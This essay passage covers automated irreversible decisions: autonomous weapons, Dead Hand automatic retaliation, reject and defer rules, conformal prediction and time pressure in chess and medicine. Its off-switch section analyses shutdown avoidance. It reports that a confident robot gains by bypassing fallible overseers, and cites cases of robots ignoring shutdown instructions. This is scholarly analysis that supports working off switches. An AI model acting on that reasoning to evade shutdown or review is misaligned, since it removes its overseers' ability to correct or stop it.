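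Human Rights Watch replied in *Losing Humanity* (2012) that feelings also stop people from killing. Soldiers sometimes spare an enemy out of pity, and dictators have fallen because their troops refused to fire on a crowd. A robot without anger would also lack any reluctance its designers had not built in, so it would obey an unlawful order as readily as a lawful one if its rules allowed both. Arkin's governor is meant to supply that reluctance. It works only if the robot can tell a fighter from a civilian, and Asaro objected that this requires understanding what people intend.

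Arkin asks only that robots do better than soldiers, and he has supported a pause on their use until someone can show that they do. Many people seem to share his concern with relative error. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a survey experiment with a large sample of Americans, found that attitudes to autonomous weapons depended significantly on whether people thought them more prone to error than weapons under human control. However, the army survey shows only that soldiers behave badly, not how a robot would behave in the same streets. Angry soldiers are also not the only alternative to robots, since armies can rest, discipline and replace their troops.

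### Threats that nobody can call off

The economist Thomas Schelling gave a different reason to remove human choice. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he argued that being able to reconsider can weaken a threat. A country may threaten to answer an attack with nuclear weapons, but doing so after an attack could lead to its own destruction. An enemy who expects its leaders to back down for this reason may not believe them. If the leaders could not change their minds, the enemy would have to take the threat seriously.

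Suppose a challenger gains 10 if the defender yields and loses 100 if the defender retaliates. Let p be the chance of retaliation. The challenger's expected gain is

10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p

Suppose a challenger gains 10 if he attacks and the defender does not retaliate, and loses 100 if the defender does. If the probability of retaliation is p, his expected gain from attacking is 10(1 − p) − 100p, or 10 − 110p. This is negative when p is greater than 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent, so he does better not to attack. If he thinks the defender's leaders would retaliate only 1 time in 20, he expects to gain 4.5, so he attacks. An automatic response raises p almost to 1, and he would then expect to lose nearly 100.

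The automatic response also fires when its sensors raise a false alarm. If they have a 1 per cent chance of doing so each year, the chance of an accidental war over thirty years is about 26 per cent. If the Soviet Union had connected its missiles directly to the satellites that Petrov was monitoring, the missiles would have launched in September 1983.

By the same arithmetic, deterrence does not need certainty. Suppose officers would retaliate against a real attack 1 time in 5, and against a false alarm, which they would usually recognise, 1 time in 100. The challenger would still expect to lose 12 by attacking, so he stays away, but the chance of accidental war over thirty years falls to about 0.3 per cent. With these numbers, automation adds a great deal of danger and no useful deterrence. It could be worth having only if the challenger doubted that the officers would respond at all, for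 instance because he expected to kill their leaders first.

The Soviet Union built its Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, for that situation. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how it worked. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it could not, it passed the authority to launch to a more junior officer in a protected bunker. A person still made the final decision, and a satellite warning alone would not have started the process. Perimeter may still be working in some form.

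Perimeter may even have given Soviet leaders more time. Nicholas Thompson reported in *Wired* in 2009 that one of its developers saw it as a way to restrain leaders who might launch too soon. A leader with an unclear warning could switch the system on and wait, confident that someone would retaliate if the attack proved real. But Moscow kept Perimeter secret from the United States, so it could not help deter an American attack.

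Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own version of Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand", partly because newer missiles leave less time to respond. Like Perimeter, their system would be for retaliation after a nuclear attack. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, worry that a state could use the same kind of system to protect a conquest.

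Their experiments tested whether this would work. In an imagined crisis in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens to use a nuclear weapon if NATO sends missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. In one version, President Putin would decide whether to carry out the threat, while in the other an artificial intelligence system would launch automatically if it detected a NATO attack. Respondents in both versions were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, so they had little reason to think the machine was a bluff.

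The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the British public. Those who read about the automatic system put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. Twenty per cent of the first group strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line, against 10.9 per cent of the second. The first group also thought an accidental launch more likely, by over 13 points. The second experiment, with about 1,060 people, left out a sentence stressing that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The automatic threat was still more believable, but the difference in willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

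In October 2024 Schwartz and Horowitz tested both versions on 117 members of parliament. The members were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the red line when the threat was automatic. But they did not find the automatic threat more believable, and put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both cases. This fits poorly with Schelling's argument that automation works by making retaliation seem more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members were less sure of their estimates when the threat was automatic, or thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them.

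If automation does make threats more effective, it helps the invader in this scenario as much as it would help a defender. NATO could answer with an automatic threat of its own. Each side would then have given up the ability to stop after a false alarm, and a mistake by either system could start a war that neither government chose.

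## The case for machines that pass uncertain cases to people

A rule does not have to decide every case. New York judges did worst with the riskiest defendants, and Rambachan's reanalysis favoured replacing their decisions mainly where they made systematic mistakes. This suggests dividing the work, so that a machine decides the cases it handles well and people decide the rest. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes a similar division at Facebook and other social media platforms, where an algorithm filters out posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate and human moderators screen the others.

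Machines that pass uncertain cases to people are attractive for irreversible decisions because careful human attention is scarce. A judge with forty files to read today could spend the whole day on the five hardest if a program settled the other thirty-five correctly. Someone has to identify those five. Choosing the ones the program is least sure about is right only under special conditions, although it is the obvious method and the first that engineers worked out.

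### Chow's rule

The earliest rule came from work on machines that read printed characters. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) considered characters corrupted by bad printing or electrical noise. His machine could name a character or reject it. He weighted errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the rule with the lowest expected total. VisionBib's *General Character Recognition Issues*, an annotated bibliography, credits him with introducing rejection into classification.

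In its simplest form, the rule takes one line to derive. Suppose an error costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing and a rejection costs c. If the machine's best guess has probability m of being right, guessing costs 1 − m on average and rejecting costs c. The machine should therefore guess when

m > 1 − c

and otherwise reject. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a rejection that costs 0.2, so that the machine answers only when it is more than 80 per cent sure. It doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 88 or 96 per cent, because the decision is the same. If there are only two possible answers and a rejection costs more than 0.5, the machine should never reject, since even a coin toss would be cheaper.

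Chow also considered fixing the share of cases the machine may reject and then minimising its errors, which suits an office with a set number of clerks. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the reject rate changes with the threshold. Suppose a designer raises the highest acceptable chance of error from 10 to 11 per cent, and the machine then decides two more cases in every hundred. Each of those cases has between a 10 and 11 per cent chance of being wrong, so the change adds about 0.2 errors per hundred cases. The designer can work this out without checking any answers, provided the machine's probabilities are correct.

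A program's estimated probabilities often contain errors. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule then no longer gives the best trade-off between mistakes and cases passed to people, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. For example, when a program claims 95 per cent confidence in a diagnosis, it might be right 95 per cent of the time for most diseases but only 80 per cent of the time for one rare disease. A stricter threshold for that disease would catch mistakes that a single threshold lets through.

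Separate thresholds also make sense when one mistake is worse than the other. A program that advises on life support might assign a penalty of 100 to wrongly withdrawing treatment, 10 to wrongly continuing it and 5 to passing the case to a team of doctors. If q is the probability that withdrawal is right, withdrawing has an expected penalty of 100(1 − q), which is below 5 only if q is above 0.95. Continuing has an expected penalty of 10q, which is below 5 only if q is below 0.5. The program could therefore continue treatment by itself when the probability that continuing is right is just over 50 per cent, but it could withdraw treatment only when the probability that withdrawal is right is above 95 per cent. The doctors would decide the cases in between. A designer can thus require a much higher probability for the irreversible option without sending every case to a person.

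### When the person can also be wrong

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every case the machine rejects, whoever receives it. That is reasonable for smudged letters, which a clerk can nearly always read, but a doctor or judge who receives a hard case may well get it wrong.

Let p be the machine's chance of error on a particular case, e the person's chance of error on the same case, L the loss from a wrong decision and c the cost of the review. If the machine decides, the expected loss is pL. If the person decides, it is eL + c. The machine should decide alone when pL is less than eL + c, and dividing by L gives

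p < e + c/L

The right-hand side is the deferral threshold. Mozannar and Sontag prove the version without a review cost, in which the best system defers whenever the person is at least as likely as the machine to be right. They note that a cost for consulting the person is easy to add to their analysis.

Suppose the person errs in 2 per cent of such cases and a review costs 5.

- If a mistake costs 20, the threshold is 0.02 + 5/20 = 0.27
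- If a mistake costs 1,000, the threshold is 0.02 + 5/1,000 = 0.025

When little is at stake, the machine should decide a case itself even if it has a one in four chance of being wrong, because human review would cost more than it saves. When a mistake costs 1,000, the machine should pass to a person any case with more than a 2.5 per cent chance of error.

Higher stakes make the cost of review matter less, but they never lower the threshold below e. If a doctor has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging a case and the machine has a 6 per cent chance, the machine should decide it, however serious a mistake would be. Lobel found it puzzling that lawmakers insist more firmly on human deciders as the stakes rise. The formula partly supports the lawmakers, since more cases should go to people as L grows, as long as people judge those cases better than the machine does. When people judge them worse,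 higher stakes increase the harm from passing the cases to them.

However, the harm from review, c, is not always fixed. When a commander has received a missile warning, review does harm mainly by taking time, and the delay does more harm when more lives are at risk. If the delay adds a 10 per cent chance of suffering the whole loss, L, then c is 0.1L and the threshold stays at 0.12 whatever the stakes. High stakes favour review much less clearly when the harm from delay grows with them.

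The formula also gives no weight to a right to a human decision. Someone who believes in that right could subtract its value, v, from the cost of review, making the threshold e + (c − v)/L. With e = 0.02, c = 5, L = 1,000 and v = 15, the person should decide whenever the machine's chance of error is above 1 per cent, even though the person's own chance of error is 2 per cent. Asaro would refuse to assign the right a value. Anyone who considers the right important but not absolute, however, has to choose some value for v, even if only implicitly.

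### Learning to defer

Nobody knows p and e for a new case, so a system has to estimate them from old ones. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) called their method for this "learning to defer". They showed that it reduces to rejection with a fixed penalty when the person's expected loss is the same on every case.

Their main example is a program that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer. It is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment, so under Chow's rule it would pass these to a doctor, who can run more tests. But the doctor may be even worse at recognising them. If the program misses 30 per cent of unpigmented melanomas and the doctor misses 40 per cent, the program should decide despite its uncertainty. The program should also hand over some cases about which it is fairly confident. If it misjudges a skin condition 5 per cent of the time and a doctor misjudges it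 1 per cent of the time, the case should go to the doctor, provided the review costs little. The best rule therefore depends on the difference between the program's error rate and the doctor's, not on the program's uncertainty alone.

The same reasoning applies to bias. Madras and colleagues imagine a bail program whose predictions are uncertain for a group of defendants, working with a judge who is prejudiced against that group. If the program passed its uncertain cases to the judge, those defendants would go to the person most likely to treat them unfairly.

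To train such a system, a designer needs records with the facts of each past case, the right answer and the person's answer. Mozannar and Sontag's program gives a score to each possible answer and one more to the option of deferring. The scores are positive and add up to one, and the program takes whichever option scores highest. On each past case, training tries to reduce

−log(score of the right answer) − h × log(score of deferring)

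where h is 1 if the person got that case right and 0 if not. Every case therefore pushes up the score of the right answer, but only the cases that the person got right push up the score of deferring.

With enough data and a flexible enough program, the scores become proportional to the relevant probabilities. If a case has two possible answers, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and a person has a 90 per cent chance of getting it right, the three probabilities add up to 1.9. Dividing each by that total gives scores of 0.37 and 0.16 for the answers and 0.47 for deferring, so the program hands the case over. If the person had only a 60 per cent chance, the scores would be 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, and the program would decide. Statisticians call this quantity consistent because training on it eventually leads to the best possible rule, even though it is not the number of errors.

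A simpler method would be to train the program to predict on its own, estimate separately how often the person is right, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail when the program can learn only simple patterns. In their example, the cases fall into two groups. The person judges the larger group perfectly, but no straight line through the data separates that group's right answers from its wrong ones. A straight line would work well for the smaller group. A program that is limited to one line and trained to reduce its average error across both groups will do badly on both. If the designer trains the program and the deferral rule together, the program can ignore the larger group, which the person will handle, and learn the smaller one well.

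The program that performs best alongside a person may perform badly alone, because it never learned to handle the cases that the person was supposed to take. A hospital that relies on such a program cannot simply let it run unaided when the specialist is away.

Most tests of these methods use simulated people. Madras and colleagues found real decision records hard to get, so they added artificial decision-makers to existing data: one accurate, one biased and one inconsistent. Deferral made the combined system more accurate or fairer even when the decision-maker was biased or inconsistent. Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on photographs, offensive language and chest X-rays, with artificial experts for the X-rays. An artificial expert does not get tired and is not swayed by the machine's view, so these results show that the training works but are weak evidence of how it would perform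 with real judges and doctors. Many courts also lack the records that training needs, because the outcomes for jailed defendants are missing.

### Several reviewers and limited time

A hospital usually has more than one doctor, and the best rule is easy to extend to several. The system compares its own chance of being right with each doctor's and gives the case to whichever has the highest. Training such a system is harder, as Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*. The usual approach extends Mozannar and Sontag's method by adding a deferral score for each expert and rewarding every expert who was right. If six of eight experts got a case right, training gives it seven times its ordinary weight, even though such cases tend to be easy and it hardly matters who decides them.

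One fix is to reward only the correct expert who already has the highest score. But training then lowers the scores of other experts who were also right, and a specialist in a rare condition may gradually stop receiving cases. Montreuil and his co-authors instead estimate the machine's answer and each expert's reliability separately. In their tests on image and forest-cover data, only their method remained stable as they added experts. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that many earlier methods can also miss a perfect division of labour even when the program can learn one.

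Experts have limited time, which restricts how these systems are trained as well as how they are used. The standard training method requires every expert to judge every case. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) consult at most one expert per case, and concentrate on the experts and cases where the rules still under consideration disagree most. They matched the standard method's accuracy with fewer than 40 per cent of the queries. Staff also change, and a system that has learned one doctor's weaknesses may be wrong about her replacement. In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) trained a system to estimate a new expert's strengths from a small number of past decisions, in one test as few as twenty. It performed nearly as well as a system trained on complete records. Their experts were artificial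 too, each always right on about 80 per cent of the categories and always wrong on the rest, a much tidier pattern than any real doctor's.

None of this limits how many cases reach the reviewers once the system is running, but the threshold formula suggests a way to do so. The expected gain from a review is (p − e)L − c, so a court with too few reviewers should start with the cases where the gain is largest. Suppose that a review costs 5. In one case, the machine has a 30 per cent chance of error, the reviewer has a 25 per cent chance and a mistake costs 100, so the gain is zero. In another, the machine has a 10 per cent chance of error, the reviewer has a 2 per cent chance and a mistake costs 1,000, so the gain is 75. The court should review the second case, even though the machine is more confident about it.

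The reviewer's knowledge also affects e. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, study a system that chooses an expert and what extra information to give them, with a fee for each. It must choose before seeing the information. For each expert, it finds the information source, or no source, that gives the lowest expected total cost, and then compares the experts.

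A scan can change who should get the case. Suppose a mistake costs 100, a general doctor charges 1, a specialist charges 4 and a scan costs 2. The general doctor errs in 10 per cent of such cases without the scan and 3 per cent with it. The specialist errs in 5 per cent without the scan and 4 per cent with it.

| Who decides | Without the scan | With the scan |
|---|---|---|
| General doctor | 10 + 1 = 11 | 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 |
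| Specialist | 5 + 4 = 9 | 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 |

Without a scan, the specialist is the better choice, but the cheapest plan is to order the scan and send it to the general doctor.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out in a 2005 book, gives a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. It works with any model and needs only cases with known answers, whereas learning to defer needs a record of people's past decisions.

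In the common version, the designer sets aside some cases, say 99, that the model did not see in training. For each one, the designer records the model's error, which is one minus the probability it gave to the right answer. The designer then takes the 90th smallest of these 99 errors, so that the set will contain the right answer 90 per cent of the time. If that error is 0.65, the set for a new case includes every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.35. If the model gives "guilty" 0.9 and "innocent" 0.1, the set contains only "guilty". If it gives them 0.55 and 0.45, the set contains both.

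Conformal prediction provides a natural rule for deferral, in which the machine decides when the prediction set contains exactly one answer and otherwise passes the case to a person. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to tell when language model agents are likely to be wrong, lists conformal prediction among the methods that offer guarantees without assuming any particular distribution of the data. The model doesn't have to be well calibrated, but a bad model will produce more sets with several answers.

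However, the guarantee covers all cases taken together. Suppose the system has a target of 90 per cent and handles 1,000 cases, each with two possible answers. It returns both answers in 200 cases, which guarantees that the right one is included, and a single answer in the other 800. It can get 100 of those 800 wrong and still meet its target. The machine would then be deciding 800 cases alone, with an error rate of 12.5 per cent. It could also do better than its target for most defendants and much worse for a small group. Designers can set separate targets for known groups, but only if they have enough past cases from each.

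The guarantee also assumes that a new case resembles the old ones, in the sense that it was equally likely to appear anywhere among them. With a threshold set on earlier data, the guarantee would not have covered the sunlight that caused the Soviet satellites' false alarm in 1983. A set with two answers also does not show that a person would choose better between them, so the method gives a rough estimate of p but does not estimate e.

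A language model agent that works through many steps raises a further difficulty. Lin and colleagues point out that good calibration at each step does not imply good calibration for the whole task. If each of 20 steps has a 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 82 per cent if the errors are independent. It could be as low as 80 per cent if the errors never coincide, or as high as 99 per cent if they always do. Errors in an agent's work tend to be connected because each step builds on earlier ones. Lin and colleagues therefore suggest looking at whether intervening now would change the outcome. For an agent about to send a payment or delete a file, this means checking before that step, since a low confidence score at the end of the task comes too late. (How well such scores pick out the right cases is the subject of a later section.)

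### The off-switch game

So far, the designers have decided when the machine hands over to a person. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell considered whether a machine that chose for itself would have any reason to let a person stop it. Their robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and let a person decide whether to switch the robot off. Its only goal is to do what is good for the person, but unlike the person, it is unsure whether the act would be good.

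Let u be the value of the act to the person. Acting at once is worth E[u], the average over what the robot thinks possible, and switching off is worth 0. A person who knows u will allow the act only if u is positive, so asking is worth E[max(u, 0)]. This can never be less than either of the others:

E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

Good used the same inequality to show that free information never lowers expected utility. Here the information is the person's decision. If the robot were certain of u, the two sides would be equal and it would gain nothing by asking, so it has a reason to leave the switch alone only because it is unsure what the person wants.

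Take an act that is worth +10 or −20 with equal chance. Acting at once is worth −5 on average, and not acting is worth 0. A perfect overseer allows the act only when it is good, so asking is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. If the overseer errs 20 per cent of the time, whichever way the truth lies, asking is worth

0.5 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 20 = 2

If the overseer errs 40 per cent of the time, the same sum gives −1, which is worse than not acting. The break-even error rate is one in three. But an overseer who wrongly refuses 40 per cent of good acts and never allows a harmful one still makes asking worth 3. For an irreversible act, an overseer who refuses too often may be far more useful than one who makes fewer mistakes but allows some disasters.

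A confident robot also has a reason to bypass overseers who make mistakes. Suppose it estimates that an act has a 95 per cent chance of being worth +10 and a 5 per cent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is then worth 8.5 on average, while asking an overseer who errs 20 per cent of the time is worth 7.4. If the robot's estimate is right, people gain when it acts without asking. But if the chance of success is really 50 per cent, the robot will still act without asking, and people will lose 5 on average when asking would have gained them 2.

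Ryan Carey made this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018). CIRL is the broader theory of human and robot cooperation to which the game belongs. Carey gave examples in which a robot ignored an instruction to shut down because its designers had made a mistake in its model of human values. The argument that a robot will leave its off switch alone may therefore fail when the designers have made a mistake, which is when the switch is most useful. Carey concluded that designers should not rely on the robot's uncertainty alone to make it obey.

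Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, has a related objection, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference. A robot that learns from people will become less uncertain over time. Once it has learned everything it expects to learn from watching and asking them, it has no reason to let them stop it, even if it has learned the wrong thing. Defenders of the game can correctly reply that a well-designed robot would never become wholly certain. But the objection still holds, because even an uncertain robot has no reason to let a person stop it if it doesn't expect the person's next answer to tell it anything new.

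The game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant to the choice. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), by Andrew Garber and colleagues including Russell, drops this assumption. It finds that a robot may do best to avoid being switched off even when the person is perfectly rational, because each may know something the other does not. A person might stop a useful repair because only the robot can see the crack in the pipe. The robot could often solve this problem by reporting what it saw, but only if the person had reason to believe the report and time to check it.

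The game makes other assumptions that matter just as much in practice. The robot loses nothing by asking, the person always answers, and the robot does not try to influence the answer. The main lesson is therefore that uncertainty gives a machine a reason to accept human control if the machine estimates its uncertainty accurately and the person is good enough at the decision. Designers who cannot be sure of both need an off switch that works regardless of what the machine calculates.

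### Asking, waiting and trying something reversible

A machine's alternatives to acting work in different ways, though people often call them all "deferral." Suppose an agent managing a hospital's files is about to permanently delete 3,000 patient records because they look like duplicates.

If the agent defers, the records manager decides whether to delete the records. The result then depends on her judgment, and she may know no more than the agent. If the agent instead asks whether any clinic still uses the old numbering system, it gets a fact and still makes the decision itself. Asking is better when a person knows something specific but has no time to study the case. In their work on advice, Montreuil and colleagues mention a 2025 method, Learning to Ask, that uses human feedback in this way to improve a single program's prediction. However, the agent may ask about the wrong thing or misread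 the answer, and nobody else reviews the decision.

The agent could also wait a month to see whether anyone opens the records. Waiting takes up nobody's time, but it helps only if something informative is likely to happen during the month.

Finally, the agent could move the records to an archive from which staff can restore them, and delete them later if nobody complains. This reduces L, the loss from a mistake. In the bet from the off-switch game, suppose a reversible version of the act brings the same gain of 10 but loses only 4 if it goes wrong. Its expected value is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3, more than the 2 from asking an overseer who errs one time in five. A reversible step may be the best choice when reviewers are unreliable or busy, because it does not depend on anyone judging the case correctly in advance. Kennedy's blockade had some of this appeal, though a step that can be called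 off may still set off events that cannot be reversed.

These options work well together. Archiving the records gives the manager a month to look at them, and her questions may reveal something neither she nor the agent knew. But each option needs a default for when no one answers. Keeping the records is an easy default because it does little harm. For a patient on a ventilator, continuing treatment is usually the safer default, though it may mean more days of suffering. After a missile warning, there may be no safe default, and whoever wrote the instructions for an unanswered call will already have made the decision.

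## Does more time lead to better decisions?

When a machine hands a case to a person, the decision usually takes minutes or days longer. That extra time may let people think again or cool off, even if no new facts arrive. Most of the good evidence on whether more thinking time helps comes from chess, and most of the good evidence on cooling off comes from American gun laws.

### How time buys accuracy

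Psychologists often describe quick choices with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, someone choosing between two answers keeps a running total of small pieces of evidence. Each piece is unreliable, so the total wanders, but on average it moves towards the right answer. The person decides when the total reaches one of two bounds, one for each answer. A cautious person sets the bounds further apart, so the total takes longer to reach either but is less likely to reach the wrong one by chance.

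Let v be the drift, the average speed at which the total moves towards the right answer, and let a be the distance from the starting point to either bound. On a scale where the random wandering has size 1,

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

average time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. An easy choice has a high drift, because the evidence points clearly one way. With invented values, and time in minutes, the formulas give:

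| | Bound at 1 | Bound at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy choice (v = 2) | 98% right, 0.5 minutes | Over 99.9% right, 1.0 minutes |
| Hard choice (v = 0.5) | 73% right, 0.9 minutes | 88% right, 3.0 minutes |

Raising the bound from 1 to 2 improves accuracy on both choices, but far more on the hard one. A person who keeps the bound at 1, however, spends nearly twice as long on the hard choice as on the easy one and still gets it wrong more often. An observer who saw only the times and results would conclude that slow decisions are worse, even though more time would have improved either choice.

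Extra time also helps less and less. On the hard choice, moving the bound from 1 to 2 adds 15 percentage points of accuracy and takes about 2 more minutes. Moving it to 3 adds only 7 points and takes another 2.4 minutes. The model assumes that evidence keeps arriving at the same rate, but a judge who has read a short file four times will probably get almost nothing from a fifth reading.

Studies of timing therefore have to separate the time people are allowed from the time they take. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann (2017) review studies of both in *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*. Researchers treat the time people choose to take mainly as a clue to how they decide, and impose time limits to find out how behaviour changes when people have less time. Confusing time allowed with time taken has caused much of the disagreement about whether slow decisions are good ones.

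### Grandmasters with three minutes and with seven seconds

Chess suits this kind of research because a clock times every move and a computer can assess it. In 1998 and 1999, the organisers of a leading tournament at Wijk aan Zee in the Netherlands held a very fast tournament alongside the ordinary one. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, compared 104 pairs of games in which the same two players met at both speeds. All twenty players were grandmasters, including the world champion, Garry Kasparov. They had about 3 minutes a move in the ordinary games and 7.5 seconds in the fast ones.

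A chess program scored each move by how much worse it was than the best move available, on a scale where 1 is roughly the value of a pawn. The average loss, which Vidulich and Tsang call the expected blunder per move, was 0.20 in the ordinary games and 0.38 in the fast ones. The players made mistakes on 20 per cent of their moves in the ordinary games and 27 per cent in the fast ones, and their mistakes in the fast games were about half a pawn larger. Eighteen of the twenty players did worse with less time.

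In the ordinary games, losers had an average error of 0.39 and winners 0.15, so the increase of 0.18 from playing fast was about three quarters of the difference between losing and winning. Although the players had 96 per cent less time, their average error did not quite double, so grandmasters can evidently use much of what they know within seconds.

Vidulich and Tsang also studied eleven world championship matches, in which players had 150 minutes to divide as they liked among their first 40 moves. They averaged more than 6 minutes a move on moves 11 to 20, but less than 2 minutes on moves 36 to 40. Moves that took under a minute were generally better than slower ones, except on moves 36 to 40, when many players were short of time and their quick moves became much worse. Once players received more time after move 40, they slowed down and made fewer errors. A quick move was therefore a sign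 of good play only when the player had chosen to move quickly.

### Why slow moves are often worse

Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026), in *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, reported a result that seems at first to favour speed. They studied more than 215,000 moves from about 3,600 professional chess games and checked whether each move was the one a powerful chess engine rated best. They compared moves by the same player in the same game, and left out the first fifteen, which players often know by heart.

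In games where each player had at least two hours, each extra minute spent on a move was associated with a 1.8 percentage point lower chance of finding the best move, while each extra ten minutes left on the clock was associated with a 0.8 point higher chance. In blitz games, where each player has 3 to 10 minutes in total, players who spent an extra ten seconds on a move were about 9 points less likely to find the best one. The decline was steady from the fastest tenth of moves to the slowest, so a few obvious moves played quickly do not explain it.

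These results fit the Dutch tournament once we separate the time spent on a move from the time remaining. Players took longer over moves they found hard, and they got hard moves wrong more often. Among moves that took equally long, they did better when they had more time left. Sunde and colleagues stress that this benefit appears in their data only after they account for the time spent on the move.

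Sunde and colleagues tried to remove differences in difficulty between chess positions. They adjusted for how much computing the engine needed to analyse a position and for the gap in quality between the best move and the next best. They also used a program trained to imitate human players to measure how easily a person would see the right move. Slow moves were still worse. The researchers suggest that players sometimes find a position harder than these measures predict. For instance, a player may never have studied that sort of endgame.

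Another possible explanation is that thinking for longer makes players choose worse moves. Sunde and colleagues mention research in which weaker players were more prone to overthinking, though they found no such difference in their own data. They can't rule this explanation out, because nobody assigned the thinking times at random. But if overthinking were the main cause, grandmasters should have benefited from having only 7.5 seconds, and nearly all of them played worse.

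Sunde and colleagues take the standard drift-diffusion model to predict that longer decisions are better when difficulty is equal. That is right if people take longer because they have raised the bound, which is the amount of evidence at which they stop. If the bound stays the same, fast and slow decisions of equal difficulty are equally accurate. The results fit better with a version of the model in which the player does not know in advance how far apart the moves are in value. If one move is clearly better, strong evidence arrives early, and the player stops soon and is usually right. A player who is still undecided after ten minutes has learned that the moves are close, or at least that she can't tell them apart. It then makes sense to settle for weaker evidence and save time for later moves.

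A hospital could easily misread a finding that its life-support decisions made over three meetings turned out worse than those made in one. Limiting every case to one meeting would probably do harm, because the difficult cases were the ones that needed three. The hospital would do better to treat a long discussion as a sign that the case should go to someone with more experience.

For irreversible decisions, the size of a mistake also matters. In the championship games, players made the fewest blunders on quick moves, but those blunders tended to be large, often worth more than a pawn. They made more blunders on slower moves, but smaller ones. Vidulich and Tsang suggest that the extra time may have prevented worse mistakes. This is plausible but hard to establish, because the slow and quick moves were made in different positions. In some of the positions where players moved slowly, several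 moves may have been about equally good, with little chance of a large mistake.

### Can experts trust their first idea?

The psychologist Gary Klein developed the best-known argument for quick expert decisions from studies of fire commanders and others who work under pressure. In his account, called recognition-primed decision making, an experienced commander recognises a fire as a familiar type, which brings a suitable action to mind. He then imagines carrying it out and acts if he sees no problem. Otherwise he changes the plan or considers another. Imagining the result is a form of deliberation, but the commander usually considers one option at a time instead of comparing several, and he often acts on the first.

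If this describes expertise in general, time pressure should do experts little harm. Vidulich and Tsang review several chess studies that seemed to show this, and none is as strong as it looks:

- Bruce Burns found that players' results in five-minute games closely matched their ratings from slow games. But this shows only that better players remain better. Everyone could be playing worse at speed without much change in the order.
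- Roberta Calderwood and colleagues, Klein among them, found that three masters played about as well in fast games as in slow ones, while three weaker players did not. Six players are very few, and the expert who scored the moves could not tell the two groups apart in the slow games, which the masters should almost always have won.
- Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon found that Kasparov's strength fell only from 2750 to 2646 rating points when he played several strong opponents at once. Later critics pointed out that a fall of this size would have taken him from first in the world to about sixtieth.

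Jerad Moxley and colleagues tested Klein's idea more directly. They gave players five minutes for each position and asked them to think aloud, then compared the first move each player mentioned with the move they finally chose. The final moves were better for both stronger and weaker players, and the improvement was greatest in hard positions. The stronger players kept their first idea 73 per cent of the time in easy positions but only 22 per cent of the time in hard ones. Each comparison was between two moves by the same player in the same position, so differences in difficulty can't explain the improvement.

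Klein seems to be right about easy and familiar cases, and wrong if he means that experts gain little from thinking about harder or less familiar ones. However, an unusual case may look familiar. The pilots of Asiana Airlines flight 214 had 26,000 hours of flying experience between them, but did not recognise that their approach to the runway was outside safe limits, and people died in the crash. The researchers Clewley and Nixon blame training that relies too much on typical events. A crew trained that way has no pattern to recognise when something unusual goes wrong.

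Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who had long disagreed about experts, agreed in a joint 2009 paper that intuition can be trusted only when the environment has regular patterns and people get enough feedback to learn them. Chess players have both, but a doctor who withdraws a ventilator never learns whether that patient would have recovered, and a missile officer may never see a real attack. People in these jobs can feel as sure of their first idea as a chess grandmaster does, even though they have far less reason to trust it.

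### Time pressure outside chess

Results from medical experiments are less clear. Van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues asked 109 people, most of them final-year medical students, to answer 16 clinical questions (*How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, 2020). One question was whether a patient could start nicotine replacement two days after a heart attack. Participants answered first from memory, then again after searching medical articles for up to 3, 6 or 9 minutes.

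Searching raised the share of correct answers from 36.1 to 64.7 per cent when participants said they had more than enough time, but only from 30.7 to 41.0 per cent when they said they had too little. When short of time, they also more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Perhaps people in a hurry stop at the first article that seems relevant.

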